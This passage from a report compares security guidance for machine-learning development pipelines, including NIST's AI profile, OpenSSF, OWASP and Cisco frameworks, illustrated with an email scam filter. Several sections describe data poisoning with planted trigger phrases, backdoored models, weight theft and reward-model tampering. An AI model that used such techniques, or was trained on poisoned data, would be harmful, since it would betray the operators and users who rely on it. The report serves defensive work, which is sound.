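- SA-10 requires developers to make only approved changes, document them and track security flaws.
- SA-11 requires a plan for continuing assessment, evidence that developers carried it out, and correction of the flaws they find. Read literally, the European Standard's provision on testing before release lacks that last step.
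- SA-15 requires a documented development process that identifies the tools and their settings. An optional extra covers quality measures, including gates. One of the Centre's examples is to allow no known vulnerabilities of medium or high severity in the delivered system.

None of the three mentions datasets, model weights or training runs. In SA-10, the Centre's examples of items to keep under change control include source code, design documents and test materials. A company can add its training data and weights, because the list of items is one of the blanks it fills in, but it has to think of adding them itself.

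The advice on live data is harder to adapt. Under SA-03, an organisation must approve any use of live data in development and protect the development environment as strongly as that data requires. This works well for the email filter, which is trained on private mail. But under SA-15, the Centre recommends that government departments test with dummy or scrambled data wherever possible. Dummy data is fine for testing a payroll program, but a model trained on scrambled emails would be of little use against real scams. Removing personal details, as the filter's data engineers do, is a reasonable compromise.

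Machine learning does come up under risk assessment, as a tool for defenders. In RA-03(04), on predicting attacks, the Centre warns that sophisticated adversaries may learn how such a tool works and retrain it "to classify malicious activity as benign". It recommends human monitoring as a safeguard. This attack is similar to the poisoning threat against the email filter, which is also a security tool. But the entry is about running security tools, so a developer looking for advice on training data could easily miss it.

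Organisations can start from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Suggested organizational security and privacy control and activity profile* (2026) instead of all 420 pages. It is a ready-made selection for systems where a breach would do a medium level of harm, such as those handling tax or health records. It is mainly for federal departments, but companies can adapt it. The selection takes account of organised criminals but not sophisticated state attackers, so a company worried about a foreign government stealing its model weights would need to add controls. The Centre again refers readers to ITSP.10.036 and ITSP.10.037 for details on implementing the controls.

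### Joint guidance with other countries

Canada co-signed the 2023 Guidelines and has since joined at least four more international papers on AI security. Agencies in other countries led all four.

The US National Security Agency produced *Deploying AI Systems Securely* with Canada and five other partners. It came out on 15 April 2024, according to *CISA releases guidance on deploying AI systems securely*, a note from the Canadian law firm MLT Aikins. The guidance is for organisations deploying AI systems, so it applies from roughly where the development pipeline ends.

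In 2025, the Centre joined the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, in a paper on trusted AI systems and secure AI supply chains. The Centre's *Joint guidance on building trust in artificial intelligence* describes the approach as risk-based, and urges organisations to assess the risks of relying more on AI and adopting language models quickly. Under this approach, a company would put less effort into securing an email filter than into securing a model that helps run a power station.

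The Centre's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* introduces the 2026 paper on agents, which came from Australia, with the US, New Zealand and the UK also taking part. The paper covers systems that use language models to plan, decide and act without a human stepping in. It is about adopting these systems, but it also matters to developers whose pipelines already include coding agents.

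The March 2026 supply-chain paper is the most relevant to people who build models. Press accounts differ on who led it. OODA Loop's *International Cybersecurity Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on AI and Machine Learning* credits Canada, but the Centre's own *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence* says that Canada "joined" Australia and six other countries. The dates also suggest that Australia led, because the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) had published the original version on 16 October. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) says it revised and expanded that version for the March edition with Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

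The paper is for organisations that develop or deploy AI, and the agencies want it to inform the questions and requirements that buyers put to vendors. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the New Zealand cybersecurity agency's page for the March edition, divides the supply chain into data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. This is more useful to a buyer than a general instruction to secure the supply chain, because each part may come from a different supplier. Many measures in Canada's Top 10 list fit the same division. For the email filter, a company might combine them like this:

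- **Data:** The company buys a collection of labelled scam emails. It asks the seller where the messages came from, keeps a copy of the version it received and checks for anomalies before training.
- **Models:** It chooses a language model that someone has vetted, signed and kept up to date. It checks the signature on the downloaded file and tests the model against known attacks.
- **Software:** It asks suppliers for a bill of materials, scans the packages and has a person review any that a coding assistant suggested.
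- **Infrastructure and hardware:** It rents machines for training and asks the provider who else can reach them.
- **Third-party services:** It hires a firm to label new emails, with a contract that forbids the firm from training its own models on them.

The agencies leave each organisation to decide which mitigations to put first and how to apply them, based on its own risk assessment. In NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, they also advise security staff to "consult detailed technical guidance and frameworks for implementation". They match the risks to NIST's classification of attacks on machine learning and, more loosely, to ATLAS, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques from the US non-profit MITRE. Those references help a security team work out what might go wrong, but the team must still decide where in the pipeline to put each check.

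According to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*, the paper's other references include the machine-learning bill of materials from CycloneDX, a project that defines machine-readable formats for such inventories. This fills a gap in the Top 10 list, because a developer who wants to follow Action 7 can use an existing format for the AI bill of materials instead of inventing one.

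## What does the US secure development framework add for AI?

Canada's Action 7 calls for a secure development framework, and NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) fits that description better than the Canadian catalogue because all of it concerns making software. In July 2024, NIST published a supplement for AI, SP 800-218A, which adds six tasks to the framework's 42. The new tasks cover training data, model weights and the monitoring of development environments. The supplement also gives AI-specific advice on 32 of the older tasks, some of it more specific than the matching provisions of the European Standard. All of it is voluntary, and it includes little guidance on how to carry it out.

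### Practices, tasks and priorities

NIST published the first SSDF in April 2020 and version 1.1 in February 2022. NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, the project's home page, lists four groups of practices:

- **Prepare the Organization (PO):** set security requirements, assign roles, train staff, choose tools and secure the environments where people develop software.
- **Protect the Software (PS):** guard code against theft and tampering, give customers a way to verify each release, and archive it.
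- **Produce Well-Secured Software (PW):** design, write, build, review and test the software with security in mind, and ship it with secure settings.
- **Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV):** look for flaws after release, fix them and work out what caused them.

Work in the different groups can overlap, so they are not stages of a pipeline. A company has to protect its code throughout a project, for example, and may be fixing a flaw in one version while it writes the next.

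Each practice is an aim, and its tasks are actions that help to achieve it. In the main framework, every task comes with examples of how to do it. Booth and colleagues, who wrote the AI supplement, left out the examples and added two columns. One gives each task a high, medium or low priority. The other lists items about AI, each marked R for a recommendation (something an organisation should do), C for a consideration (something it should consider doing) or N for a note. There are 59 recommendations, 16 considerations and 11 notes. Every item has its own code, so a customer can ask for a particular safeguard by writing its code, such as "PS.1.3.R4", into a contract.

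NIST calls the result a community profile, meaning a version of the SSDF adapted to one kind of use. Its tasks break down like this:

| Group | Practices | Tasks | Tasks new for AI | High-priority tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the Organization | 5 | 14 | 1 | 8 |
| Protect the Software | 3 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Produce Well-Secured Software | 9 | 19 | 3 | 8 |
| Respond to Vulnerabilities | 3 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
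| Total | 20 | 48 | 6 | 21 |

Booth and colleagues offer the priorities only as a starting point, and at least one looks too low for a company that builds on other people's models. Under the low-priority task PW.6.1, they suggest considering safer file formats for saving models, which leave little or no room for hidden code. For the email filter, accepting only models saved in a safe format is an easy defence against malicious model files.

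### One row in full

For example, practice PW.3, which NIST wrote specifically for AI, aims to keep data that could harm a model's security out of training and testing. Its high-priority task PW.3.1 is to analyse data for signs of "data poisoning, bias, homogeneity, and tampering", and reduce the risks as necessary, before using the data to train, test, fine-tune or align a model. Aligning a model means training it to behave as its makers intend.

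The row has three AI items:

- **R1:** Verify the data's integrity and, where anyone knows it, the provenance.
- **R2:** Choose suitable methods for analysing and altering the data. Booth and colleagues give eight examples, including anomaly detection, filtering and fact-checking.
- **C1:** Consider having a person examine the data, for instance by exploring it with charts and summary statistics.

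The last column points to related parts of NIST's AI risk management framework and to an industry list of the top ten risks for language-model applications.

For the email filter, the data engineers might confirm that each batch of mail came from the expected servers and that nobody has altered it since. Software could then look for oddities, and a data scientist could read a sample. The documents that Souly and colleagues planted all contained the same trigger phrase. A search for unusual recurring phrases might catch a crude attack like that, but a careful attacker would choose a phrase that is common in ordinary mail.

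This row is more helpful than ETSI's call for "checks and sanitisation" because it names some methods, but it doesn't match them to kinds of data. For example, fact-checking may suit encyclopaedia articles but would be no use for a set of scam emails, which are full of false statements by design.

### Protecting and tracking training data

PW.3.1 deals with data that was already bad when it arrived. A separate new task, PS.1.2, protects stored data from anyone who tries to read or change it without permission. Booth and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring of the data's integrity, and of its confidentiality if it isn't public. The email company could hash the stored messages every hour and raise an alarm if the hash changes without an approved change to the data.

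They also suggest keeping training data "if feasible", and note elsewhere that reviewing it later can help find the root cause of a flaw. Keeping the data is only a consideration, and it may conflict with privacy. Some of the filter's training messages are private, and if their owners ask the company to delete them, a later investigation will have gaps.

Under PW.3.2, a company tracks the provenance of all its data where it can, and documents which data has no known provenance. Keeping this list takes little effort, and investigators can check the listed data first if the model starts to behave unexpectedly.

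Under PW.3.3, the company adds adversarial samples to its training and test data to make the model more robust. For the filter, these might be scam emails with deliberate misspellings or invisible characters, all labelled as scams. Booth and colleagues recommend testing the samples and controlling their use. They don't give a reason, but a mislabelled batch would poison the company's own model.

PW.3.1 is a poisoning check in the AI profile but a defunct task in the main framework, so a contract that cites it should name the document. An early version of the SSDF had a different PW.3, on third-party software, which NIST later merged into another practice. Booth and colleagues then reused the number in the AI profile.

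### Weights and reward models

The AI profile goes much further on theft of weights than Canada's advice to log access. Its new task PS.1.3 is to protect weights from unauthorised access and modification. Booth and colleagues recommend storing weights apart from the training data, monitoring them continuously and giving each person or program only the access it needs. They say companies should also add stronger measures in proportion to the risk, such as encryption, hashes, digital signatures, approval by more than one person, and air-gapped environments, which have no connection to outside networks.

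The boldest advice comes under PS.1.1, an older task about storing code. Booth and colleagues recommend allowing only indirect access to model weights, and suggest companies "consider preventing all human access". In practice, staff would send requests to a service that runs the model and returns its answers, and automated jobs would move the weights from training to testing to release. An attacker who stole one employee's password could then use the model but not copy it.

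Researchers who need to examine the weights, for example to find out why a model behaves oddly, would have to run their tools inside the protected environment. Someone must also administer the service, and that person could probably get access to the weights. A laboratory with a model worth stealing may well accept these drawbacks, but they are harder to justify for the email filter. Its original weights are already public, although the fine-tuned version could help scammers practise evading the filter.

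The fine-tuned version may also have memorised private mail. Booth and colleagues advise companies to keep track of models trained on sensitive data and to decide whether to restrict these models to people cleared to see the data.

The word "human" now looks too narrow for a restriction on access to model weights, because AI agents have accounts in many development pipelines. Barring people from the weights achieves little if they can instruct an agent that can still open the file. The task itself more broadly limits access to authorised "personnel, tools, services", so a company should apply the restriction to agents too.

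PS.1.1 also recommends storing reward models separately from AI models and data. A reward model scores another model's answers during training, and the training process adjusts the main model to earn higher scores. Booth and colleagues don't explain the recommendation, but the likely reason is that anyone who can alter the scores can change what the main model learns without touching its weights or data. Separate storage makes a single break-in less likely to expose all three.

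### Monitoring during development

Companies usually watch their live systems more closely than the machines their developers use. The new high-priority task PO.5.3 is to continuously monitor how software runs and behaves in development environments for signs of suspicious activity. The monitoring covers every component that hosts a model or related resources, including weights and training datasets. Monitoring tools should send an alert when activity "involving an AI model" passes a risk threshold.

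An alert might go off when a training server starts sending a very large file to an unfamiliar address, or when a model in the registry changes although no training job has run. Each company has to set its own thresholds. The phrase "involving an AI model" is broad enough to cover what a model does as well as what people do to it, which is useful now that agents carry out development work.

Related advice under PO.5.1 adds continuous monitoring of training activity, changes to registered models, and passwords and keys left in plain text.

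Booth and colleagues also recommend logging and analysing all of a model's inputs and outputs. For the email filter, that means every message it handles. A complete log would help the company investigate an attack, but it would also create a large new store of private mail that someone could steal. The profile has no advice on how to balance this benefit against the risk.

### Advice on older tasks

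The AI profile adds some of its most useful items to existing tasks. PW.4.4, on third-party components, now includes advice to verify the integrity, provenance and security of a downloaded model, then scan and thoroughly test it before use. This is similar to the 2023 Guidelines' advice on untrusted models.

Under PW.8.2, companies should retest a model whenever they retrain it or add a new source of data. This avoids the problem that ETSI doesn't define a "major" update, and it would mean testing the email filter every week. Booth and colleagues suggest automating tests within the pipeline where possible.

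RV.2.2 covers what to do about a known flaw. A company should decide in advance when to stop using a model and when to go back to an earlier version. It should also allow for the time and money that rebuilding a model may take. Booth and colleagues suggest being ready to switch a model off at any time and carry on by other means. The email company might keep an old rule-based filter, which would catch fewer scams but be better than nothing for a few days.

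### How much it leaves to the reader

Organisations may omit items from the profile after weighing risk, cost and feasibility, because it is not meant as a checklist. This is reasonable, since hardly any small company needs an air-gapped training centre. But two suppliers can both truthfully claim to follow the profile after adopting very different parts of it. A customer should ask which tasks a supplier has adopted and why it left out the rest. Booth and colleagues recommend something similar for shared projects, where an agreement can set out who is responsible for each task and how they will show they have done it.

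Booth and colleagues also acknowledge that their guidance lacks detail. Their recommendations and considerations describe the "what", and they say a future version might add one-sentence examples of the "how". The July 2024 text was still NIST's final version in May 2026, without those examples. For now, they refer readers to the examples in the main SSDF, which deal with ordinary software. For protecting code, these include signing each change and having a named owner approve other people's changes. Both can be adapted to a training script, but it is harder to see how an owner would review a change to 13 billion weights.

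The missing examples matter most for the hardest tasks. Under PW.7.2, for instance, companies should scan all their models for backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off), but Booth and colleagues don't name a tool or technique that can find them.

Applying the five questions to two of the high-priority tasks gives mixed results:

| Question | PW.3.1: check data before use | PW.8.2: test the model |
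|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Not stated | Not stated |
| At what point? | Before training, testing, fine-tuning or aligning | After retraining or adding a data source, among other times |
| By what method? | The company chooses, with eight examples | The company chooses, with several examples under PW.8.1 |
| What evidence remains? | Not stated in the row | Documented results, with every issue in a tracking system |
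| What happens on failure? | The company reduces the risk "as necessary" | The team ranks the issues and recommends fixes |

The profile is strongest on timing and fairly good on evidence. Task PO.3.3 has companies set up their tools to record secure practices, for example through signed statements about where a dataset came from. The profile is weakest on who should carry out each task. PO.2.1 tells organisations to define roles for model development, operations and data science, but Booth and colleagues don't assign the other tasks to those roles. EN 304 223, which uses named roles, is clearer about who is responsible.

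Neither row requires a model to pass its tests before release. Under PO.4.1, companies define criteria for their security checks, so a company could block a release when a test fails, but it could also record the failure and release the model anyway. Overall, the profile is more specific than a checklist but falls well short of a process, though it would make a good agenda for the people who have to write one.

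### What it leaves out

The profile covers gathering data for a model, designing, training and evaluating the model, and building it into other software. It excludes deployment and operation, so it offers little on protecting the live mail server. The boundary is sometimes blurred, because logging everything a model receives and produces is partly an operational job. A company that sells a model for customers to run on their own machines may be unable to do this logging.

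The profile also excludes most data governance. The email company will find advice on protecting its training messages, but not on whether it may use them or when it must delete them. Booth and colleagues limit the profile to cybersecurity and refer readers to other NIST documents on privacy, bias and intellectual property.

The profile is also written for fewer organisations than its advice could help. It is meant for those that make, use or buy generative AI or "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security or public safety. A filter that only sorts mail into two groups might not count, even if it was built from a language model. Its makers can still use nearly all the advice, since a poisoned dataset is just as much of a problem for them.

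### Code written by AI

Booth and colleagues deliberately make no distinction between code written by people and code written by AI, and assume that a company should check all source code for vulnerabilities before using it. In 2024 this was a minor point about coding assistants. It matters far more now that AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, including code that trains and tests new models.

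It still seems right to test AI-generated and human-written code to the same standard. A flaw does the same damage whoever wrote it, and a lighter check for either kind of code would give developers a reason to mislabel their work. In July, the security non-profits CIS and SAFECode (2026) released a more recent guide, based on the SSDF, which also recommends that AI-generated code go through the same testing, review and validation as human-written code.

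Equal treatment is harder to achieve in practice, because AI can produce code much faster than people can read it. Under PW.7.1, a company may choose human review, automated analysis or both, so it could drop human review and still follow the profile. Booth and colleagues expect automated tools to do most of the security work. They are stricter about software design, calling for review both by automated tools and by a qualified person who was not involved in the design. If an AI agent produced the design, the person who instructed it should probably count as involved.

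A second copy of the same model is a weak substitute for an independent reviewer, since it may well miss the same flaws. The profile was not written for this arrangement. A company that relies on a second copy should at least add a different model or a conventional scanner.

The lack of any distinction between human-written and AI-written code does the most harm in record-keeping. Suppose a company learns that a coding model it used in March tends to leave out a certain security check. If nobody recorded which model wrote which changes, the company has to search all its code. Booth and colleagues already suggest recording the versions of compilers and other build tools. Adding the coding model's name and version would be a small step, and it would not require testing AI-written code differently.

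### The executive order and the next version

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI had instructed NIST to write the profile. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but NIST did not withdraw the profile. A copy of the SSDF home page from that month, NIST (2025), still had a sentence linking the profile to the order. By April 2026 the page no longer had that sentence but still offered the profile as final. The revocation changes little for companies, because following the profile was always voluntary.

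NIST is revising the main framework because of another order, Executive Order 14306 of June 2025. NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2 is Available for Public Comment* (2025) announced a draft on 17 December, with comments due by 30 January 2026. NIST gave 31 March as the target for the final version in a slide presentation. The home page still listed version 1.1 as final on 13 April, and there has been no clear public sign of a finished version 1.2 since.

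The draft *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) doesn't mention AI. It leaves out the profile's six new tasks, so anyone who wants them will still need that separate document. It adds two practices for software in general. One of them, PO.6, covers improving security processes over time, including updating scanners as new threats appear.

PS.4, on reliable updates, would suit the email filter well. Its tasks include releasing an update in stages and being able to reverse it. The company could try each week's model on a small share of mailboxes, wait a day for complaints, and return to the previous model if too much legitimate mail disappeared. One of the draft's examples is to prevent unauthorised returns to a vulnerable version, which would stop an intruder from quietly restoring a model the company had withdrawn because of poisoning.

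### Federal suppliers

For a few years from September 2022, US federal agencies had to obtain a statement from each software producer that it followed certain SSDF practices. The rules, set out in Wiley Rein's *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate In Favor Of A Risk-Based Approach* (2026), were a response to the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which intruders hid malicious code in a software company's updates and reached several federal agencies. Producers vouched for themselves on a standard form, which turned the SSDF into a checklist even though NIST never meant it to be one.

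The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, ended the requirement on 23 January 2026. Its director's memo, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), made each agency's head responsible for the security of what runs on the agency's network. According to Mondaq's *Software De-Simplified*, the memo called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and said it put compliance ahead of real investment in security.

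This criticism has some merit, because a signed form is weak evidence that anyone did the work. But the form was one of the few cybersecurity requirements that applied to suppliers across all agencies, and suppliers may now face different demands from each. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware and write their own policies for checking it, and they may continue to use the form. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) notes that the SSDF is still among the guidance they can use.

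The change removes little that was specific to AI, because OMB based the form on the main framework, which has no tasks on training data or weights. An agency buying an AI system can now write tasks from the AI profile into its contract, but it doesn't have to.

Agencies can also ask for a software bill of materials. The cybersecurity agency CISA updated the minimum contents of these documents in July 2026, and they must now list every component, including the dependencies of dependencies. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance* (2026) reports that the update applies to AI systems but adds no fields for them. CISA instead refers readers to a separate list for AI that it issued with other G7 countries in May.

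### Newer NIST work on AI

NIST has started two other projects that cover some of what the profile leaves out. In August 2025 it proposed five control overlays for AI. An overlay is a selection from NIST's general catalogue of controls, the one Canada adapted, with changes for a particular use. The five are for generative AI assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The overlay for predictive models, which covers fine-tuning, should suit the email filter.

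The second project is a cybersecurity profile for AI, which NIST published as a preliminary draft in December 2025. It builds on the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's guide to managing security across an organisation, and covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. It is therefore aimed more at a head of security than at a pipeline engineer, who will probably get more from the overlays and SP 800-218A.

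## What have industry and open-source groups published?

Industry and open-source groups have published some of the how-to guidance that NIST left out of its AI profile. An OpenSSF white paper is probably the most useful to a pipeline engineer, because it lists the people, threats and free tools relevant to each stage. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, has the requirements that are easiest to test. Google, Cisco and the Cloud Security Alliance also have frameworks, but these explain risks better than they explain checks. Several of the publishers, or their sponsors, sell security products or training.

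### OpenSSF's secure pipeline

OpenSSF published *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)* in August 2025. Ericsson researchers wrote the original for telecoms companies, and researchers at Dell helped extend it to other industries. OpenSSF said at the launch that the team had found little practical advice on securing machine-learning pipelines with the open-source tools that developers already use. The paper is for data scientists who know little about security and security staff who are new to machine learning.

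DevOps teams often draw their work as a loop in the shape of a figure eight, because monitoring leads back to planning. OpenSSF widens the loop to take in data and models, then divides it into nine stages. A product security engineer works on all nine. The table shows who else takes part, with one of OpenSSF's example attacks and one of its suggested tools for each stage:

| Stage | Who else takes part | Example attack | Example tool |
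|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning and design | Solution architect, machine-learning engineer | An intruder copies a model file that the designers left unprotected | Threat Dragon, for mapping data flows and threats |
| 2. Data engineering | Data engineer | An attacker puts forged messages in a spam dataset | Great Expectations, for checking incoming data |
| 3. Experimentation | Data scientist | A downloaded model has a hidden backdoor | MLflow, for recording experiments |
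| 4. Pipeline development and testing | Data scientist, software developer, test engineer | An attacker corrupts the test data so that a bad model passes | Giskard, for testing models |
| 5. Continuous integration | Machine-learning, test and infrastructure engineers | The build fetches a malicious package with a familiar name | ModelScan, for finding hidden code in model files |
| 6. Continuous deployment | Machine-learning and infrastructure engineers | An attacker swaps a tested model for another | Argo CD, for keeping deployments in line with an approved configuration |
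| 7. Continuous training | Machine-learning engineer | An insider replaces the weights just before retraining | Evidently, for spotting changes in the data |
| 8. Model serving | Machine-learning engineer | An attacker copies the model by querying it | Garak, for trying attacks on a language model |
| 9. Monitoring | Machine-learning engineer | An attacker sets off so many false alarms that staff ignore the real ones | WhyLogs, for summarising inputs and outputs |

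OpenSSF gives each role a name, such as "Pang the Product Security Engineer", and a short biography. It says the roles show who is accountable at each point, but each stage has two to four people and no one in charge. Grear, the data governance analyst who makes sure data use complies with privacy law, is not assigned to any stage. A company that trains its email filter on private mail should add her to the data engineering stage.

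The paper's reference architecture is a diagram of the whole pipeline, with its stages divided into three areas: planning, experimentation and development, and staging and operation. Colours distinguish manual steps, automated steps and artefacts. OpenSSF then redraws the diagram several times, adding people, threats, controls and tools in turn. A dashed line around everything represents a secure environment, where staff have only the access they need and tools come from trusted sources and are updated regularly. An engineer can use the diagram to find each point where a dataset or model moves between areas, since those points are natural places for a check.

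The threats come from OWASP's 2023 list of the top ten risks for machine learning. Supply-chain attacks threaten every stage except monitoring, so checking only the downloaded model would leave most of the pipeline exposed.

### Data engineering in full

The data engineering stage turns raw data into datasets for training and testing. OpenSSF lists three threats at this stage. In its example of data poisoning, which is almost the same as the email filter's problem, forged training data teaches a spam detector to accept malicious mail. In its supply-chain example, an insider changes the mix of data sources. The third threat, model skewing, exploits user feedback. Scammers could open thousands of accounts and mark scam messages as legitimate, so that the filter gradually learns to let them through.

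OpenSSF recommends eleven measures, which fall roughly into four groups:

- **Storage:** Protect data according to its sensitivity, with strong encryption where necessary. Guard it against tampering, test the backups, and set limits on how long to keep it.
- **Access:** Use a formal process for granting access, log who uses the data, and set separate permissions for data of different trustworthiness.
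- **History:** Keep versions, control changes, and never let a processing job delete or replace the original data. Label each source with a trust level and track where its data goes.
- **Scanning:** Run regular vulnerability scans for possible poisoning, using up-to-date tools.

The trust levels are the most distinctive part. The email company might give a high level to mail that its own staff labelled, a medium level to a collection it bought and a low level to reports from users. Low-trust data would need extra vetting before anyone trained on it. Keeping the groups apart also stops a data-cleaning job from accidentally mixing them. If the pipeline recorded how much data came from each group, a reviewer could spot the insider's change to the mix, though OpenSSF doesn't make this connection. OpenSSF acknowledges that trust levels become harder to apply as datasets grow.

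OpenSSF suggests five tools for the stage. Great Expectations and Deequ test data against rules the company writes, DVC keeps versions of datasets, ARX removes personal details, and YData Profiling charts gaps and outliers. OpenSSF calls the first two a first line of defence against poisoned data, which seems overstated. They would reject an email with a missing date or an impossible label, but 250 correctly formatted forged emails would pass. The advice on scanning for poisoning doesn't help much either, because OpenSSF names no scanner that can do it.

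The measures are better at limiting the damage once someone reports forgeries, because the company still has the original data and knows which datasets used it. GUAC, another OpenSSF tool, is meant to show which models then need retraining. OpenSSF recommends asking a subject expert about data that merely looks odd, since an anomaly may be a real event. For example, a sudden wave of emails about unpaid parcel fees could be a poisoning attempt or a real scam campaign.

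### Checks later in the pipeline

Some of OpenSSF's advice on later stages is close to process-level guidance. For example, the person responsible for security testing an automated training pipeline should sign it before it is used. Given the same inputs the data scientists used in their experiments, the pipeline should produce a model that behaves much like theirs. OpenSSF recommends keeping a signed reference model for this comparison. The email company could run the test with a fixed set of old mail, and a large difference might mean someone had altered the training code.

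In the most complete gate, suggested for safety-critical systems, the company evaluates the model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even its administrators can't tamper with. The environment issues a signed record of the model, the test data and the score, and the deployment system accepts only models that score above a set threshold. This prevents staff from exaggerating the result or leaking the test data. But the gate catches only problems that the test detects, so a filter with a hidden trigger could still pass.

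OpenSSF acknowledges that its tools have limits. Conventional code scanners may miss an unsafe way of saving a model, and dependency scanners don't cover weights or the origin of training data. OpenSSF also says that CycloneDX doesn't yet cover key parts of a machine-learning pipeline, but this may be out of date, because its own reference list mentions a CycloneDX bill of materials for AI.

Five of the main tools are free OpenSSF projects, including Sigstore for signing and SLSA for build records.

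### OWASP's lists of risks

OWASP has published several AI documents with different purposes. Its Top 10 lists are meant to raise awareness of risks. They cover machine learning (2023), AI agents, and applications built on language models. NIST's AI profile cites the language model list.

OWASP (2026) had released the latest edition of that list by 2 September. Prompt injection ranks first, with disclosure of sensitive information second and excessive agency third, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Excessive agency means giving an AI system more tools, permissions or freedom to act than it should have. Supply-chain risks are fourth and data and model poisoning fifth. Most of the other risks, such as misinformation and poor handling of a model's output, concern finished applications more than the pipeline.

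For the first time, OWASP compared experts' opinions with a large set of real incidents. *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, by the security software company CyberSaint, reports weights of 75% for a community vote and 25% for incident data. The data covered 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify.

Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have fallen outside the top ten on incident data alone. CyberSaint reports that OWASP attributes this to years of defensive work, which has stopped many attacks from succeeding. This is plausible, but a low count could also mean that victims don't notice or report attacks, or that experts overrate the danger. If OWASP is right, a company without those defences is still at high risk despite the low number of incidents.

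Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that opinion and evidence match more closely on disclosure of sensitive information. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, which matters to any company whose coding agents can change its pipeline.

Security companies benefit if readers of these rankings conclude that AI needs new tools. Four such companies became sponsors of the project around its launch, and OWASP published praise for the list from several firms that sell protection for AI. The list's founder is a senior executive at another security company, Exabeam, and OWASP runs a directory of commercial products. None of this shows that the ranking is wrong, and people who sell defences often know the attacks well.

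### OWASP's guidance and requirements

The AI Exchange is OWASP's reference work on threats and controls. More than 70 experts, including researchers and vendors, write it, and OWASP calls it a "living publication" because they revise it constantly. It became an OWASP flagship project in March 2025, as OWASP's *AI Security Overview* notes. The revisions keep it current, but a contract that cites it should give the date of the version cited, or the supplier's duties could change without either side agreeing.

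*OWASP GenAI Security*, an online directory, lists OWASP's governance checklists alongside guides to red teaming. The checklist for language models is written for executives and for legal, privacy and security managers, so a pipeline engineer will find little in it to automate.

OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) is much better suited to automation. The latest stable version is 1.0, and OWASP is working on 1.01. The standard has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, including chapters on training data, changes to models and the supply chain. OWASP leaves out governance, risk assessment methods and product recommendations.

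Each requirement belongs to one of three levels. Level 1 is a baseline for every AI system, level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make important decisions, and level 3 is for likely targets of sophisticated attackers. The email filter processes personal data, so its makers should aim for level 2.

Requirements have to be testable. The *Preface* to an earlier draft excluded "subjective or aspirational guidance", which would rule out a provision like ETSI's duty to build systems that withstand adversarial attacks. One requirement in version 1.0 is "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule", which means the passwords or keys that an AI agent uses must change at set times. An auditor can compare the company's written schedule with its records. But a schedule of once every ten years would also pass, and the requirement doesn't specify who changes the credentials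 or what happens if they miss a date.

A companion wiki to the AISVS fills some of the gaps by describing, for each requirement, the attacks the control should stop, the steps an auditor should take, the evidence to collect and the maturity of the available tools. OWASP also suggests building the requirements into CI/CD pipelines. Its separate AI Testing Guide sets out a general method for testing AI systems for security and other aspects of trustworthiness. Of OWASP's AI documents, the AISVS with its wiki is probably the best starting point for a company that wants to write automated checks.

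### Frameworks from Google, the Cloud Security Alliance and Cisco

Google published its Secure AI Framework in 2023. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as Google's approach to managing AI risk. The framework addresses data poisoning, prompt injection, model theft and tampering, and unsafe output. Google sells cloud services for building and running AI, so it has both long experience and a commercial interest in the advice it gives.

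The Cloud Security Alliance wrote its *MLOps Overview*, released in August 2025, for decision-makers, architects and builders. The overview divides the work into design, model development, operations and continuous feedback, and lists 12 threats. The Alliance also argues that "MLOps" should cover language models and AI agents, instead of each having its own term. A shared term would make it harder for a company to leave its agents out of its security programme.

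The overview contains very little about how to secure anything. In the operations stage, a new model goes into use after an approval process if it meets quality criteria, but the overview mentions no security criteria. The Alliance says it has left cybersecurity roles to a later paper, although it does describe a security team's duties. It planned four papers for 2025, ending with a reference architecture for MLSecOps that would give end-to-end guidance. The Alliance advertises its paid training and certificate exams on the same page as the overview.

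The framework from Cisco, which sells security products for AI, is mainly a catalogue of attacks. Chang and colleagues sort these into 19 objectives (what the attacker wants), 40 techniques (ways of getting it) and 112 subtechniques (more specific versions of the techniques). The catalogue leaves out exact tools and commands because they change too quickly. Security staff can use it to plan test attacks and to describe incidents consistently.

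The part most relevant to the pipeline is a separate list of 22 supply-chain threats, including hidden code in model files, label tampering, and attackers swapping artefacts inside the CI/CD pipeline. 25 of the 112 subtechniques concern harmful content, such as profanity and unauthorised legal advice. These may matter for a chatbot, but not for a filter that only sorts email.

Chang and colleagues intend to match each objective with controls, but they acknowledge that the first release only partly does this. For now, an engineer may look up an attack and not find out how to stop it. The framework is also supposed to provide a common language, but some of its codes need checking. OB-005 means system manipulation in the main text but persistence, where an attacker keeps a lasting foothold, in the appendix.

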